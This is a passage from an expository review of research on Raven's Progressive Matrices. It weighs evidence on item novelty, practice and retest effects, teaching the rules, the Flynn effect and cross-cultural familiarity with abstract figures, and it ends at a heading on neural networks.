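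A learning account explains the reversal. When a combination comes back, people can reuse what worked before, but only if they remember it and recognise that it applies. If people with a large working memory capacity are better at this, capacity will matter more on repeated items. The same person could both learn from earlier items and be hindered by them, as the interference account proposes. An experiment that compares only new and repeated items measures the balance between these two effects, which could depend on how similar the items are and how far apart they come.

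Little and colleagues also reported that they could not reproduce the novelty effect in their 126 students. They used the same list of 11 new items and added novelty to a model that already predicted success from a student's capacity and an item's position. The novelty term was small and not statistically significant. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the term estimates whether new combinations are harder or easier for everyone, while the interference account is about whether capacity matters more for them. The researchers addressed that question only by comparing the pattern of correlations in their data with the pattern in Wiley's, without a formal test.

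The small novelty term also does not rule out that new combinations make items harder. The editors ordered the items largely by failure rate, so they would have placed items that new combinations made harder nearer the end. A model that controls for position would therefore hide much of the effect.

The counterbalanced experiment is the best evidence of the three, and it gives little reason to think that working memory is important on the matrices because solvers meet new combinations. It suggests that people carry something over from one item to the next, and that some people carry over more than others.

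### Whether rules get easier with use

If people learn from earlier items, a rule should become easier each time it returns. John Raven, the inventor's son, acknowledged in 2008 that people learn while working through the test, and Verguts and De Boeck (2002) found evidence that they pick up rules as they go. But *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices* points out that most of the studies that found learning either modified the items or made learning easier, for instance by giving people feedback or more exposure to the items. Other researchers have found that an item's position affects what it measures, which could be due to learning, tiredness or a shortage of time.

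Lozano and Revuelta (2020) analysed the Advanced test as people normally take it and found that all of Carpenter's rules became harder with practice. The only signs of improvement were in dealing with how the figures were drawn. However, Raven had not designed his items around these rules, so later items may have contained other difficulties that the analysis wrongly attributed to the rules. Lozano, Revuelta and Embretson therefore analysed the responses of the 765 recruits who had taken Embretson's test, which follows Carpenter's taxonomy.

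Their model adds a practice term to the basic model of difficulty:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = θ − Σ *w*·α + Σ *w*·*u*·δ.

The symbols θ, α and *w* have the same meaning as before. The new quantity *u* is the number of times earlier items have used the same type of rule, and δ is the effect of each earlier use. If δ is positive, the rule gets easier with practice, and if it is negative, the rule gets harder. In the full version of the model, δ can differ from person to person.

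Item 25 of the test has two progressions, and progressions occur eight times in earlier items. Suppose a progression starts with a difficulty of 0.4 and each earlier use lowers this by 0.03 (both values are invented). By item 25 its difficulty has fallen to 0.4 − 8 × 0.03 = 0.16. For a person with an ability of 1, and ignoring the item's other features, the right-hand side is 1 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.68, so *P* is about 0.66. Without practice it would have been 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, and *P* would have been about 0.55. The tiny reductions from each use can add up to a noticeable effect by the end of a test.

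The table sets the results beside the number of items in which each feature appears.

| Feature | Items that have it | Change with practice |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative pairwise progression | 9 | Easier |
| Distribution of three values | 12 | No clear change |
| Figure addition or subtraction | 13 | Harder on average, but easier for 19% of recruits |
| Constant in a row | 14 | Harder |
| Distribution of two values | 3 | Harder |
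| Overlay | 24 | Harder |
| Fusion | 7 | Harder |
| Distortion | 3 | No clear change on average, but easier for 37% of recruits |

Progression was the only rule that clearly became easier, and it was also the rule people were most likely to know already. The recruits probably did not learn during the test that things can increase step by step. They may have learned to notice more quickly when a row of figures does so, which doesn't involve learning a new rule.

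The results for distribution of two values would be the most interesting, since that rule is the most likely to be new, but they come from only three items, and the last two use the rule three times each. If using the rule three times in one item is more than three times as hard as using it once, the rule would appear in the model to get harder with practice. The evidence on distortion is equally limited, because distortion appears only in items 29, 31 and 34. Improvement over three items at the end of a test is weak evidence that more than a third of the recruits learned to deal with it.

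Addition and subtraction appear often enough to be more informative. Most recruits got worse at this rule as the test went on. Those whose estimates suggested improvement tended to score higher on a separate battery of ability tests, which Lozano and colleagues take as a sign that learning during the test is related to intelligence. That may be right, but abler recruits might also cope better with whatever else makes the later items hard. The 19% is approximate too. The model estimates each recruit's improvement from right and wrong answers to only 13 items, so its estimates will show improvement in some recruits by chance and miss it in others who did learn.

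Lozano and colleagues suggest that some rules became harder because the recruits grew tired or lost interest. They doubt that the later items had hidden extra difficulty, because an item's position did not improve predictions of difficulty beyond what the rules and drawings explained. This is limited evidence, since some rules became easier and others harder, and these changes could cancel out overall. Everyone also met the same kinds of item in the same order, from those predicted to be easy to those predicted to be hard. The model can estimate the effect of practice only from later items being easier or harder than their rules imply. Giving each person the items in a different random order would separate practice from the peculiarities of particular items much better.

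The model also counts every earlier use of a rule as practice, even if the person failed the item and never noticed the rule, and it assumes that the eighth use helps as much as the first. If a rule stops being new after one or two successful encounters, most of the improvement would come early, and a linear model could easily miss it. The version that let practice effects vary between people for addition and distortion predicted the recruits' answers better than the others, but no version fitted the data well.

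Within one sitting, progression is the only matrix rule that shows much sign of becoming routine. This doesn't establish the premise that items stay new, because a rule can also fail to get easier if people already knew it before they started, and tiredness could hide some learning. The researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from the recruits' answers, because they had no record of which rules each recruit already knew.

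## Teaching the rules and repeating the test

Experimenters can remove some of the novelty by explaining the rules before the test or by giving the test twice. If the matrices are hard mainly because people have to discover the rules, explaining them should make most items easy. It might also change who does well, since skill at discovering rules would no longer help.

### Four experiments with the rules given in advance

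Lösche ran four such experiments with Marcus Hasselhorn and Jennifer Wiley, who had led the earlier work on new combinations. They gave the rules plain names, calling a constant "always the same", a progression "progress", a distribution of three values "one of each", and addition and subtraction "plus" and "minus". They left out distribution of two values, partly to keep the instructions short, and used the 26 items of Advanced Set II that can be solved straightforwardly with the remaining rules.

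In the first experiment, 644 pupils aged 10 to 16 from secondary schools in Frankfurt watched one of two videos. The standard three-minute video followed the test manual and told pupils to look for rules without naming any. The other took nearly seven minutes and used coloured animations to point out the rules in four practice items. The researchers chose children because older people might have solved almost everything once they knew the rules. All the pupils also took working-memory tests, which included repeating digits backwards and remembering patterns after rotating them mentally.

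| Experiment | People | Items solved, standard instructions | Items solved, rules given | Correlation with working memory, standard instructions | Correlation with working memory, rules given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 644 pupils | 9.6 | 11.9 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 366 pupils | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 393 pupils | 6.6 | 8.9 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 47 undergraduates | 13.7 | 16.3 | Not reported | Not reported |

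Knowing the rules helped significantly in every experiment except the second. In that experiment, some rooms were so cramped that pupils could have copied from one another, and the two groups happened to differ in working memory. When the researchers compared only pupils with similar working memory, those who knew the rules solved about 1.5 more items, but the correlations still did not differ. For the third experiment, the researchers put dividers between the pupils, and the results were close to those of the first.

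The pupils in the third experiment also had to write down the five rules after the practice items, and on average they remembered 2.8. Those who remembered none did about as well on the test as pupils who had never heard the rules, which suggests that the rules helped and not just the longer video.

People still got many items wrong after being taught the rules, which may be the most surprising result. In the first experiment, pupils who knew the rules missed 14 of the 26 items, compared with 16 for the others. In the three experiments where the video clearly helped, it reduced errors by only about 12 to 21%. Forgetting explains some of this, but the undergraduates remembered 3.4 rules on average, had no time limit and still missed nearly ten items. Most of the difficulty must therefore come from something other than not knowing which rules to expect, such as matching the figures or keeping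 several rules apart.

The researchers tracked the undergraduates' eyes to see whether knowing the rules changed how they worked. Those who knew the rules spent 52% of their time on an item before first looking at the answer options, compared with 44% for the others. They also switched less often between the grid and the options, 0.30 times a second compared with 0.37. Both changes suggest more constructive matching, in which the solver works out the answer before looking for it. The overall share of time spent on the grid hardly differed.

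### Whether discovering rules is a separate ability

Working memory predicted scores at least as well when people knew the rules as when they didn't. If working memory mattered mainly for discovering the rules, its correlation with scores should have been lower when people already knew them. Lösche and his co-authors therefore suggested that discovering the rules depends on something else, and that once people have been taught them, the remaining task is goal management, for which working memory is important.

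If this explanation is right, people's scores should be less closely related to other tasks that require discovery once they know the rules. In the second experiment, pupils watched a blue dot move among twelve circles and tried to predict where it would go next. How quickly they found the pattern correlated at about 0.57 with their matrix scores, whether or not they knew the rules. In the third, they thought of unusual uses for a brick, a wooden board and a paper cup. The number of ideas was only weakly related to matrix scores in both groups. Neither task isolates discovery well. The dot task, for example, was also closely related to working memory.

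Lösche later tried again with 109 students and better-established reasoning tests. The students worked on half of a set of matrix items, watched the rule video and then worked on the other half, with the order of the halves varied. The share of items they solved rose from about 65% to 71%.

| Other test | Correlation with matrices before the video | Correlation after the video |
|---|---|---|
| Figural analogies | 0.54 | 0.59 |
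| Letter sets (find the odd one out) | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Number series | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Digits backwards | 0.31 | 0.33 |

None of the changes was significant. The first three tests all have hidden rules, so their correlations with the matrices should have fallen if they had depended on a shared ability to find such rules. The correlation with working memory again did not rise.

The eye movements suggest another explanation for the rises in the first and third experiments. Constructive matching puts extra load on working memory, so a video that encourages it could strengthen the correlation even if discovering the rules plays no part. The researchers also considered whether people who don't know the rules find the right idea partly by luck. If so, the scores should have become more reliable when luck mattered less, but they did not.

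The experiments can't settle whether discovery is a separate ability, because the video probably removed little of the discovery. Lösche concedes that the students already knew about adding things or sharing them out evenly, and that the video mainly reminded them of these ideas. The students still had to work out which rule applied to which figures. The video also left out distribution of two values, the rule they were least likely to know.

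### Teaching only the difficult rules

Krautter, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) taught such a rule in *Test Preparation in Figural Matrices Tests*. They used four rules for combining the figures in the first two cells of a row. Addition and subtraction were the easy ones. The difficult ones were intersection, which keeps only what the two cells share, and single element addition, another name for distribution of two values.

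The researchers recruited 287 adults online and randomly assigned them to learn no rules, the two easy rules, the two difficult rules or all four. Everyone then had up to 90 seconds for each of 26 items. Participants built each answer from a set of 20 symbols, so they could not rely on eliminating wrong options, and the researchers could see which rules they had applied correctly.

The table shows the share of rules that the median person in each group applied correctly. The last column gives the lower quartile for the difficult rules, meaning that a quarter of the group scored at or below this value.

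| Rules taught | People | Easy rules | Difficult rules | Difficult rules, lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 89% | 84% | 40% |
| Easy only | 68 | 92% | 87% | 62% |
| Difficult only | 78 | 95% | 95% | 89% |
| All four | 67 | 95% | 92% | 79% |

People who learned only the difficult rules did best, even on the easy rules, which they hadn't been taught. Krautter and colleagues measured the differences with Cliff's *d*, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, minus the probability of the reverse. Compared with teaching nothing, *d* was 0.39 for teaching the difficult rules, 0.19 for teaching all four rules, and 0.04 for teaching the easy rules. The result for all four rules fell just short of statistical significance, and the result for the easy rules could easily be due to chance.

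Krautter and colleagues had expected the full training to work best. They suggest that people who learned four rules paid less attention to the two they needed most. They also think that knowing the difficult rules makes the whole item easier to solve. This seems plausible because the items contained about three rules on average, and a person puzzling over an intersection has less time and attention left for the addition in the same item. They doubt that people instead carried over a general understanding of the test from one pair of rules to the other, since learning the easy rules did not help with the difficult ones.

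The participants were well educated, and many got nearly everything right, so there was little room for the easy rules to help. The advantage of learning two rules over learning four was also fairly small (0.23), and the finding needs to be replicated. Still, the lower quartiles show a large benefit for people who would otherwise have struggled with the difficult rules. Together with the modest gains in Lösche's experiments, this suggests that teaching a rule helps most when people would not readily think of it themselves.

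### Coached and uncoached people in the same test

Other studies have found larger benefits than Lösche did. Levacher, Koch and colleagues, in *You Can Play the Game Without Knowing the Rules*, gave 882 people a matrix test and explained its rules to only some of them. Those who were told the rules solved 61% of the items, and the others solved 41%. Schneider, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching the underlying rules of figural matrices in a short video*, showed students either a video of less than 14 minutes about the rules or a video on an unrelated subject. In two experiments, with 112 and 229 students, the rule video raised the average score by at least 1.19 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average student who has seen the rule video would outscore about 88% of those who haven't.

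Scores on a separate intelligence test, which the students took before the video, correlated about 0.55 with matrix scores in the first experiment and 0.40 in the second. The correlations were similar with and without coaching, so the video raised matrix scores without making them much worse at predicting performance on other reasoning problems.

This holds only when everyone has had the same preparation. Suppose half the people taking a test have seen the video, regardless of their ability. If the correlation within each half is *r* and coaching raises scores by *d* standard deviations, the correlation in the whole group is

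*r* / √(1 + *d*²/4).

With *r* = 0.55 and *d* = 1.19, this gives a correlation of 0.47 in the combined sample. The correlation is lower because some of the differences in matrix scores now reflect who saw the video, which does not predict how people will do on the other test. *Increasing Intelligence Test Scores* (Schneider, 2022) reports that the correlations were indeed lower in the combined samples than in the separate groups.

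Coaching can affect an individual much more than the drop in the correlation suggests, because a coached applicant could easily outscore a more able one. Krautter and colleagues point out that preparation materials are often expensive, which puts poorer applicants at a disadvantage. Levacher and colleagues recommend giving everyone the same materials before an important test. They found that the items had much the same statistical properties in both groups, so teaching the rules need not ruin a test.

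### Taking the test again

People also improve when they retake a test, even without teaching. The review *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (2025) gives average gains on cognitive tests of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when the second test is identical and 0.22 to 0.23 when it has different items. But when the new items differ only in surface features, the gain is often almost as large as with identical items. This fits the idea that new drawings alone don't make a matrix item meaningfully new. Gains are larger when the second test comes soon after the first, but can still be noticeable several years later.

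*Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* describes three kinds of possible reasons why people do better when they retake a test. Their ability may have improved, unrelated factors such as nervousness may matter less, or they may have acquired skills that are useful only on that test. These skills could include remembering particular items or learning a better way to approach all of them.

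Neaton (2023), in *Mechanisms and Implications of Retest Effects in Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices*, tried to separate the effect of remembering items from the effect of a better approach. The 555 Michigan State University students in the analysis took part online in two sessions about a week apart. Some did the same 18 Raven items twice, others did different items the second time, and a control group did an unrelated task in the first session. The time limit was ten minutes. The students were not told which answers were right, so remembering an item would mainly have saved time.

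Scores rose slightly between sessions, and the gain was not significantly larger for students who saw the same items again. Neaton concluded that the students had learned a strategy and that memory for items was not responsible. The evidence for ruling out memory is weak, because the change between sessions accounted for only about 0.3% of the variance in scores, and with so small a gain it is hard to tell whether one group improved more than the other. The averages in the review suggest that seeing the same items again usually brings some extra benefit. Neaton also did not record the students' strategies, so the students might have improved because they felt more at ease the second time.

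Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg (2015) looked for a change of strategy in people's eye movements. They had earlier developed a method that estimates where a person's eyes are likely to go next from each place they look. People who did well on the matrices tended to scan the grid systematically, cell by cell and row by row, and seldom switched to the answer options. In the 2015 study, 35 people took the Advanced test in two sessions. Changes in how they scanned the items accounted for about a third of the variance in their score gains, and the remaining gains were not significant after the researchers allowed for these changes.

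This is more direct evidence for strategy than Neaton's, but it doesn't show that better scanning caused the higher scores. In Lösche's fourth experiment, just telling people the rules changed where they looked, so someone who learned to recognise the rules in the first session might scan the grid more systematically in the second because of that. The sample was also small, so a real gain from some other source could easily have failed to reach significance.

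### What a practised score means

Matrix scores can still correlate with a person's other abilities after a practice session. Neaton's students took number series and letter sets tests in the second session. Among those who had taken the matrices twice, the combined score on these tests correlated 0.47 with the first matrix score and 0.56 with the second. This difference was significant, which might suggest that practice improves the test.

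But the second matrix test and the other reasoning tests took place on the same day, so someone who was tired or distracted would probably have done worse on all of them. The control group gives a fairer comparison, because these students took the matrices for the first time on the same day as the other tests. Their correlation was 0.50, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two. Practice did not make the matrices useless as a measure of reasoning, but it is uncertain whether it made them better.

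After training, matrix scores can still predict other abilities even if those abilities have not improved. For example, a training video that raised everyone's score equally would leave all the correlations unchanged. To show that fluid intelligence has increased, researchers would have to find improvement on tasks where the rules and habits learned for the matrices do not directly help.

The coaching studies were not designed to show this, because the students took the other intelligence test before watching the video. An experiment in Schneider's dissertation offers a hint. One group watched a tutorial about number series, and a comparison group watched one about matrices. The first group did better on number series, so the matrix tutorial was not a good substitute. Without a group that watched no reasoning tutorial, the experiment can't rule out a smaller benefit from the matrix tutorial.

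The tutorial on number series also changed how people worked. In *How to Get Better* (2021), Schneider and Sparfeldt report that people who had watched it wrote down the relations between the numbers for more of the items, and that this statistically accounted for the improvement in their scores. Taking notes is a sensible way to solve number series, but one would hardly say that it makes people more intelligent.

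### Learning from practice as part of intelligence

One can also argue that learning quickly from practice is part of intelligence, so a person who works out a good approach during the first test and uses it in the second has shown the ability the test is meant to measure. Harrison, Shipstead and Engle found that working memory mattered more on repeated combinations than on new ones. This lends the argument some support, because able people may be better at reusing earlier solutions. The 2025 review also lists general mental ability among the things that affect the size of retest gains. In *Beyond retest gains* (2026), cognitively healthy adults who benefited more from practice on a memory test also tended to reason better, though this is weak evidence about practice on the matrices.

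If this view is right, able people should usually gain more. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026) tested 203 people three times with a broad set of tasks. Overall scores rose by about 10 IQ points with each retest, but the researchers found no significant differences in how fast people improved, and therefore no link between improvement and initial ability. Being told the rules also seems to help everyone about equally. Lösche found no significant difference in benefit between pupils with high and low working memory capacity, or between students who did well and badly on other reasoning tests. But following an explanation is different from working out an approach alone, so the evidence from repeated testing is more directly relevant.

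That evidence has a weakness too, because individual gains are hard to measure. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that is not due to chance. If two scores have the same spread and the same reliability ρ, and correlate *r* with each other, the reliability of the difference between them is

(ρ − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

If scores from two test sessions each have a reliability of 0.85 and correlate 0.75, the gain between them has a reliability of only 0.10/0.25 = 0.40, so most of the apparent differences in improvement are due to chance. Pallentin and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for measurement error, but three sessions and 203 people may still not have been enough to detect modest differences in learning.

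Whether learning counts as part of the ability also depends on what the test is for. *Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* gives the example of remembering particular answers. A test of learning word pairs is meant to measure this kind of memory, but in a test of mentally rotating objects, it lets people answer without doing the rotation. On the matrices, finding a useful way to group figures seems closer to what the test is meant to measure than remembering that the answer to item 12 was option 6.

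Even if quick learning is part of intelligence, a higher score on the second test doesn't show that a person has become more intelligent. Someone who learns quickly between two tests presumably had that ability before the first one. The gain may be evidence of the ability, but only when compared with the gains of people who have had the same practice.

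## Familiarity with abstract rules across generations and cultures

The argument that Raven's matrices measure how people handle novelty assumes that the items are about equally new to everyone. Experimenters can give everyone the same practice, but people otherwise come to their first matrix test having grown up in different decades and places. Average scores have risen greatly since the 1930s, which is one reason to doubt the assumption.

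### How much scores have risen

Psychologists call the rise in intelligence test scores from one generation to the next the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. They usually express it in IQ points, with 15 points to a standard deviation. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries. Scores rose by about 4.1 points a decade on tests of fluid intelligence and 2.1 on tests of crystallised intelligence. One would expect the reverse if vocabulary and general knowledge depended on culture and the matrices did not.

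John Raven (2000) reports in *The Raven's Progressive Matrices* that the median British 20-year-old solved 9 of the 36 items in Advanced Set II in 1962 and 22 in 1992. On the Standard test, a score that put a 50-year-old in the top 5% in 1942 would have been near the bottom quarter in 1992. Average adults' vocabulary scores hardly changed between the 1940s and 1992.

The adults tested in 1992 worked at home without a time limit, which may have helped them. Raven thinks the effect was small, partly because they took the vocabulary test at home too. He also points out that people born in 1922 scored about the same at 70 as others born that year had scored at 20, which suggests a lasting difference between generations. But the relaxed conditions could also have offset some decline with age.

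*Measurement-invariant IQ trajectories* (Fuchs, 2025) cites estimates of the average gain on Raven's test that range from 2 to 7 points a decade. Scores have risen outside rich countries too. *IQ on the Rise* (Daley et al., 2003) reports gains among children in rural Kenya between 1984 and 1998, with the largest on Raven's matrices.

In several countries the gains have slowed, and some studies have found declines. Fuchs compared four representative samples from German-speaking countries, 1,223 people in all. Scores on the Standard test stayed level from 2001 to 2011 and then rose, for a total gain of 0.61 standard deviations by 2024, or about 4 IQ points a decade. But other researchers found that scores on another measure of figural reasoning fell by 4.7 points a decade in the same region between 2012 and 2022. A single change in general reasoning seems unlikely to explain both results.

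### An approach that people can learn

*A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests* (Fox and Mitchum, 2013) proposes that younger generations have learned a more flexible way of finding analogies. The paper illustrates this with strings of symbols, but letters work equally well. "AB is to CD as AB is to C_" is easy because the solver only has to copy the D. "XYZ is to ZXY as TXT is to YY_" is harder because the solver has to notice that every letter in the first half occurs twice, so the second half needs another X.

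Nothing about the letter X suggests that it belongs to a pair. The solver has to ignore which letters they are and look for a role that all of them could fill. The rule is the same as distribution of two values, and Fox and Mitchum remark that it is no less familiar than the principle people use to sort their socks. On this view, people born earlier knew about pairs but were less ready to look for them among figures that don't look alike.

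This is a theory about how people match elements across cells, so Fox and Mitchum classified the rules in Advanced Set II by how much the matching elements have in common:

| Level | What matching elements share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Appearance and position | The left column always has one dot, the middle two and the right three |
| 2 | Appearance or position, but not both | The left and right figures in each row add up to the middle one |
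| 3 | Only their role | Each element has a partner somewhere in the row |

They gave each rule the lowest level that would still lead to the right answer, and counted elements that differed only in size or shading as alike. They predicted that recent generations would have gained most on items with high levels, and that the number of rules in an item would make no difference to the gain.

### People born around 1940 and around 1990

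Fox and Mitchum compared Forbes's young British adults, born around 1940, with 1,611 students born around 1990, pooled from five studies in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and South Africa. Forbes's group had done well for its time, and the average success rates were close, at 60% and 63%. The comparison therefore shows where each generation did relatively well, but it is a poor measure of the size of the Flynn effect.

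As predicted, the younger generation's advantage was greatest on items with unlike elements. The change in an item's success rate correlated 0.60 with its level after controlling for the number of rules (95% confidence interval about 0.33 to 0.78), and −0.10 with the number of rules after controlling for level. Although both features made items harder for both generations, only level correlated appreciably with the change.

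The two groups differed in country as well as birth year. The older group included many air force recruits and was mostly male, while the younger group was mostly female. The difference in sex probably doesn't explain the result, because Mackintosh and Bennett had found that men do better on distribution of two values, a level 3 rule. The pattern also appeared in each of the five younger samples separately.

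Fox and Mitchum's classification is a weaker point because they had to guess what people of each generation saw as a single object, and they assumed that both generations saw the same objects. Their levels also correlated about 0.6 with Carpenter's ranking of the rules by difficulty, so the younger generation may have become better at certain rules rather than at matching unlike elements in general.

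### The same score from different abilities

If a later generation does better than an earlier one on some items but not on others, a total score may not mean the same thing for both. Psychologists examine this by testing for measurement invariance. An item is invariant if people of equal ability have the same chance of solving it, whatever their group.

Suppose a test is meant to measure how well people keep track of two rules. Among people who do this equally well, 70% in one generation solve a certain item and 50% in another, because the second group has more trouble matching the figures. Ten such items would give the first group an average of two extra points, even though both groups keep track of the rules equally well.

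Fox and Mitchum looked for such differences in the answers of 151 young adults (average age 19) and 72 older adults (average age 73, born around 1940). Everyone took the same 32 items between 2008 and 2010. The younger group averaged 17.1 correct answers, and the older group averaged 10.8.

The researchers also scored wrong answers by the number of rules they satisfied. For example, two people might each solve one of two three-rule items, giving both a total score of 1. If the first person's wrong answer satisfies two rules and the second person's satisfies none, the first has satisfied five rules in all and the second three.

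Older people's choices fitted more rules than those of younger people with the same total score. Fox and Mitchum conclude that the total underestimates how many rules the older generation inferred. They think older people lose more points than younger people do from being unable to match unlike elements, but fewer from losing track of rules they have found.

The effect was fairly small, equivalent to a correlation of 0.23. The generations differed on this measure for 18 of the 32 items, 11 in the predicted direction and 7 in the opposite direction. A second analysis, of the level at which people could match elements, did not support the theory once the number of rules was taken into account. Fox and Mitchum attribute this result to the answer options, few of which distinguish between the levels.

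The older group was also half a century older when it took the test, and ageing could change the kinds of mistakes people make. Fox and Mitchum reply that Forbes's participants were young and still did relatively badly on items with unlike elements. This is a good reply about matching, but Forbes's success rates can't confirm the finding about wrong answers. Guessing could also explain that finding. If younger people more often guessed at random when stuck, their wrong answers would fit fewer rules even if they had found as many rules as the older group.

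Only 5 of the 32 items showed a difference when the researchers looked just at whether answers were right or wrong. An ordinary check of measurement invariance uses only this information, so it can miss differences in how people reach a score.

### Whether a few learnable rules explain the gains

Armstrong and Woodley (2014), in *The rule-dependence model explains the commonalities between the Flynn effect and IQ*, apply a similar idea to whole tests. They argue that scores rise most on tests where a few rules solve most items, because people who learn those rules can reuse them. This would also explain why retest gains tend to be large on Raven's test.

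They sorted 14 tests into four levels. The Standard Progressive Matrices is the only test at the top level, because a few rules recur throughout and the items are grouped by rule. Cattell's Culture Fair test is one level down, since it sometimes requires new rules. Tests such as copying patterns with blocks come next, and the test of drawing a man is at the bottom. A test's level correlated 0.60 with its score gain per decade.

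With 14 tests, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation is about 0.10 to 0.86, which assumes the tests are independent, although several are parts of the same Wechsler intelligence scales. Two of the 14 are versions of Raven's matrices, whose large gains the theory was meant to explain. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.26. Cattell's test also fits the theory badly, because scores on it rose by only 1.3 points a decade, compared with 5.7 on the Standard matrices.

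Armstrong and Woodley admit that their ratings were subjective and recommend using several raters. It would also help if the raters didn't know how much scores on each test had risen. As it stands, the correlation shows that the idea is compatible with the known gains but adds little evidence for it. The item-by-item comparison is more convincing because its prediction concerned items within a single test.

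### Schooling, health and test-taking habits

John Raven doubts that more schooling explains much of the gains. He cites Flynn's calculation that longer education could account for only about 1 of the 20 points that one country's military recruits had gained. Norms, the typical scores at each age, were also similar in countries where children start school at quite different ages. Raven rejects television and computer games as explanations too, television because Irish scores were still low when most people there could watch it, and computer games because scores on verbal reasoning tests had also risen.

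These arguments count against simple versions of each explanation. Similar scores in two countries don't show that schooling has no effect, since other differences between the countries could offset it. Years of schooling are also a poor measure of what children learn. A child who sorts shapes, reads tables and answers hypothetical questions may be learning to look for abstract relations, and two school systems can teach this at different ages. Fox and Mitchum's theory is therefore partly a proposal about what schooling and modern life have taught people.

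Raven leaned towards nutrition, welfare and hygiene to explain the rise in scores. Over the same period, height and birth weight had risen and infant mortality had fallen, and differences in these measures between American ethnic groups corresponded to differences in matrix scores. He considered the evidence too uncertain to set out in detail. Infections might also matter, because a child's body fights them with resources that the brain needs to grow.

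Better health may well have contributed, but Flynn objected that the Dutch famine of 1944 caused no visible drop in scores. It is also unclear why better health would raise matrix scores so much more than vocabulary scores, or help more with items that have unlike elements than with items that have many rules. Genetic change is an even less likely cause, since a study of 69,000 pairs of Norwegian brothers found the rise within families.

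People may also be more willing now to guess on hard items instead of leaving them blank, which would raise their scores without any improvement in reasoning. Armstrong and Woodley cite research suggesting that increased guessing accounts for part of the Flynn effect. With eight options, though, guessing at 16 items adds only two points on average, far less than the 13-point rise in the British median on the Advanced test.

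### Reading figures and matrices in different cultures

If familiarity with abstract figures can differ between generations in one country, it can also differ between people in different countries. In *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing*, Gonthier (2022) reviews ethnographic and psychological evidence and relates it to the steps of solving a matrix.

The first step in solving an item is to see the grid as ordered rows and columns. People learn this from tables, spreadsheets and comic strips, and those who haven't may have trouble following a series of pictures. Reading direction also matters, because people who read from right to left tend to scan pictures that way and so reach the missing cell at the start of its row instead of the end.

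Identifying the elements also draws on learned categories. The Himba language of Namibia had no words for circle, square or triangle when researchers studied it, and shapes without names are harder to remember and to group with similar ones. Speakers of some Mayan and Tamil languages treated mirror images as the same figure even when researchers told them not to. This is sensible for most objects, but it would keep them from noticing a rule about orientation.

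Some studies suggest that the difficulty lies in the materials rather than in reasoning. Ugandan students approached verbal tests much as English students did but struggled to copy patterns with blocks. Zambian children who often made models from wire did better than English children when they could respond using wire. Ghanaian teenagers came fairly close to an English sample on Raven's matrices, but only after much familiarisation.

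The review makes a strong case that abstract figures are not equally familiar everywhere. It is less convincing on how much each difference lowers scores, because much of the evidence comes from drawings, blocks or photographs. A person without a word for "triangle" can still see that two triangles match. Many of the studies are also small and concern people with little schooling, so their results may be of little use for comparing two groups of city children. Gonthier argues that milder forms of the same differences occur within Western countries, for instance between children who read a lot and children who don't. This is plausible but needs direct evidence.

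A review of African samples by Wicherts and colleagues, cited by Gonthier, found that matrices scores were less closely related to *g* than in Western samples, and found little support for measurement invariance. Fox and Mitchum suggest a reason for the weaker relationship. Knowledge that helps on many tests makes their scores correlate most when about half the population has it. If hardly anyone or nearly everyone has it, it creates few differences between people.

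### The case for a culturally reduced test

Defenders of the test can accept all this and still say that it depends less on culture than most tests do, because it needs no reading and its instructions are short. Lupyan (2022), in *There is no such thing as culture-free intelligence*, rejects the stronger claim that a measure of intelligence can be entirely free of culture, but some tests can still depend on culture less than others.

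John Raven's main argument is that the same items are hard for everyone. In the British study of 1979, he calculated item difficulties separately for eight socioeconomic groups, and the correlations between groups ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. Correlations between American ethnic groups, and between British and Chinese children, were similarly high. He concludes that one can't dismiss group differences by saying the test is foreign to some children's way of thinking.

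This rules out the idea that the items are meaningless to some groups, since those groups' errors would then follow no common order, but it doesn't rule out unequal familiarity. If one group finds every item somewhat harder because grids are new to its members, the order of the items stays the same and the correlation remains high. Differences on a few items would also barely lower the correlation, because the test runs from very easy to very hard.

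Raven also cites evidence from Arizona that matrix scores predicted school achievement about equally well among Hispanic and other white pupils. The prediction lines for the two groups were roughly parallel but started at different heights, so an extra point on the matrices predicted about the same increase in achievement in both groups, but the same score predicted a different level of achievement in each.

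Other non-verbal tests have passed stricter checks. PsyPost's *Researchers validate Bildiren non verbal cognitive ability test across diverse demographic groups* reports that one such test measured ability in the same way among Turkish pupils and Syrian refugees. So measurement invariance between cultural groups is possible, but this result can't be carried over to Raven's matrices or to groups that differ more.

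### Comparing groups and comparing individuals

Familiarity that everyone in a group shares doesn't affect how its members rank. If all the children in a school have grown up with tables and diagrams, this can't explain why some of them score higher than others. The differences may still reflect how well they match figures, find rules and keep track of those rules. But even within one school, some children will have had more practice with puzzles than others.

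Differences in familiarity with abstract rules can produce a gap in average scores between groups. The effect is similar to some applicants preparing for a test when nobody has a record of who prepared. A test can therefore rank people well within each of two groups and still give a misleading comparison between them.

The Flynn effect shows how large such gaps can become without any genetic difference. John Raven notes that most countries with low norms in recent decades still scored above British children of 1938, and suggests that whatever raised scores over time could also explain differences between cultures. Unfamiliarity may not explain any particular gap, since health and schooling often differ too. Still, a gap in average matrix scores can't by itself show that one group reasons better than another, let alone that the cause is genetic.

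A person's result depends on the comparison group. A 50-year-old who scored near the bottom quarter in 1992 would have seemed exceptionally able by British norms from 1942.

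## Neural networks trained on generated matrices

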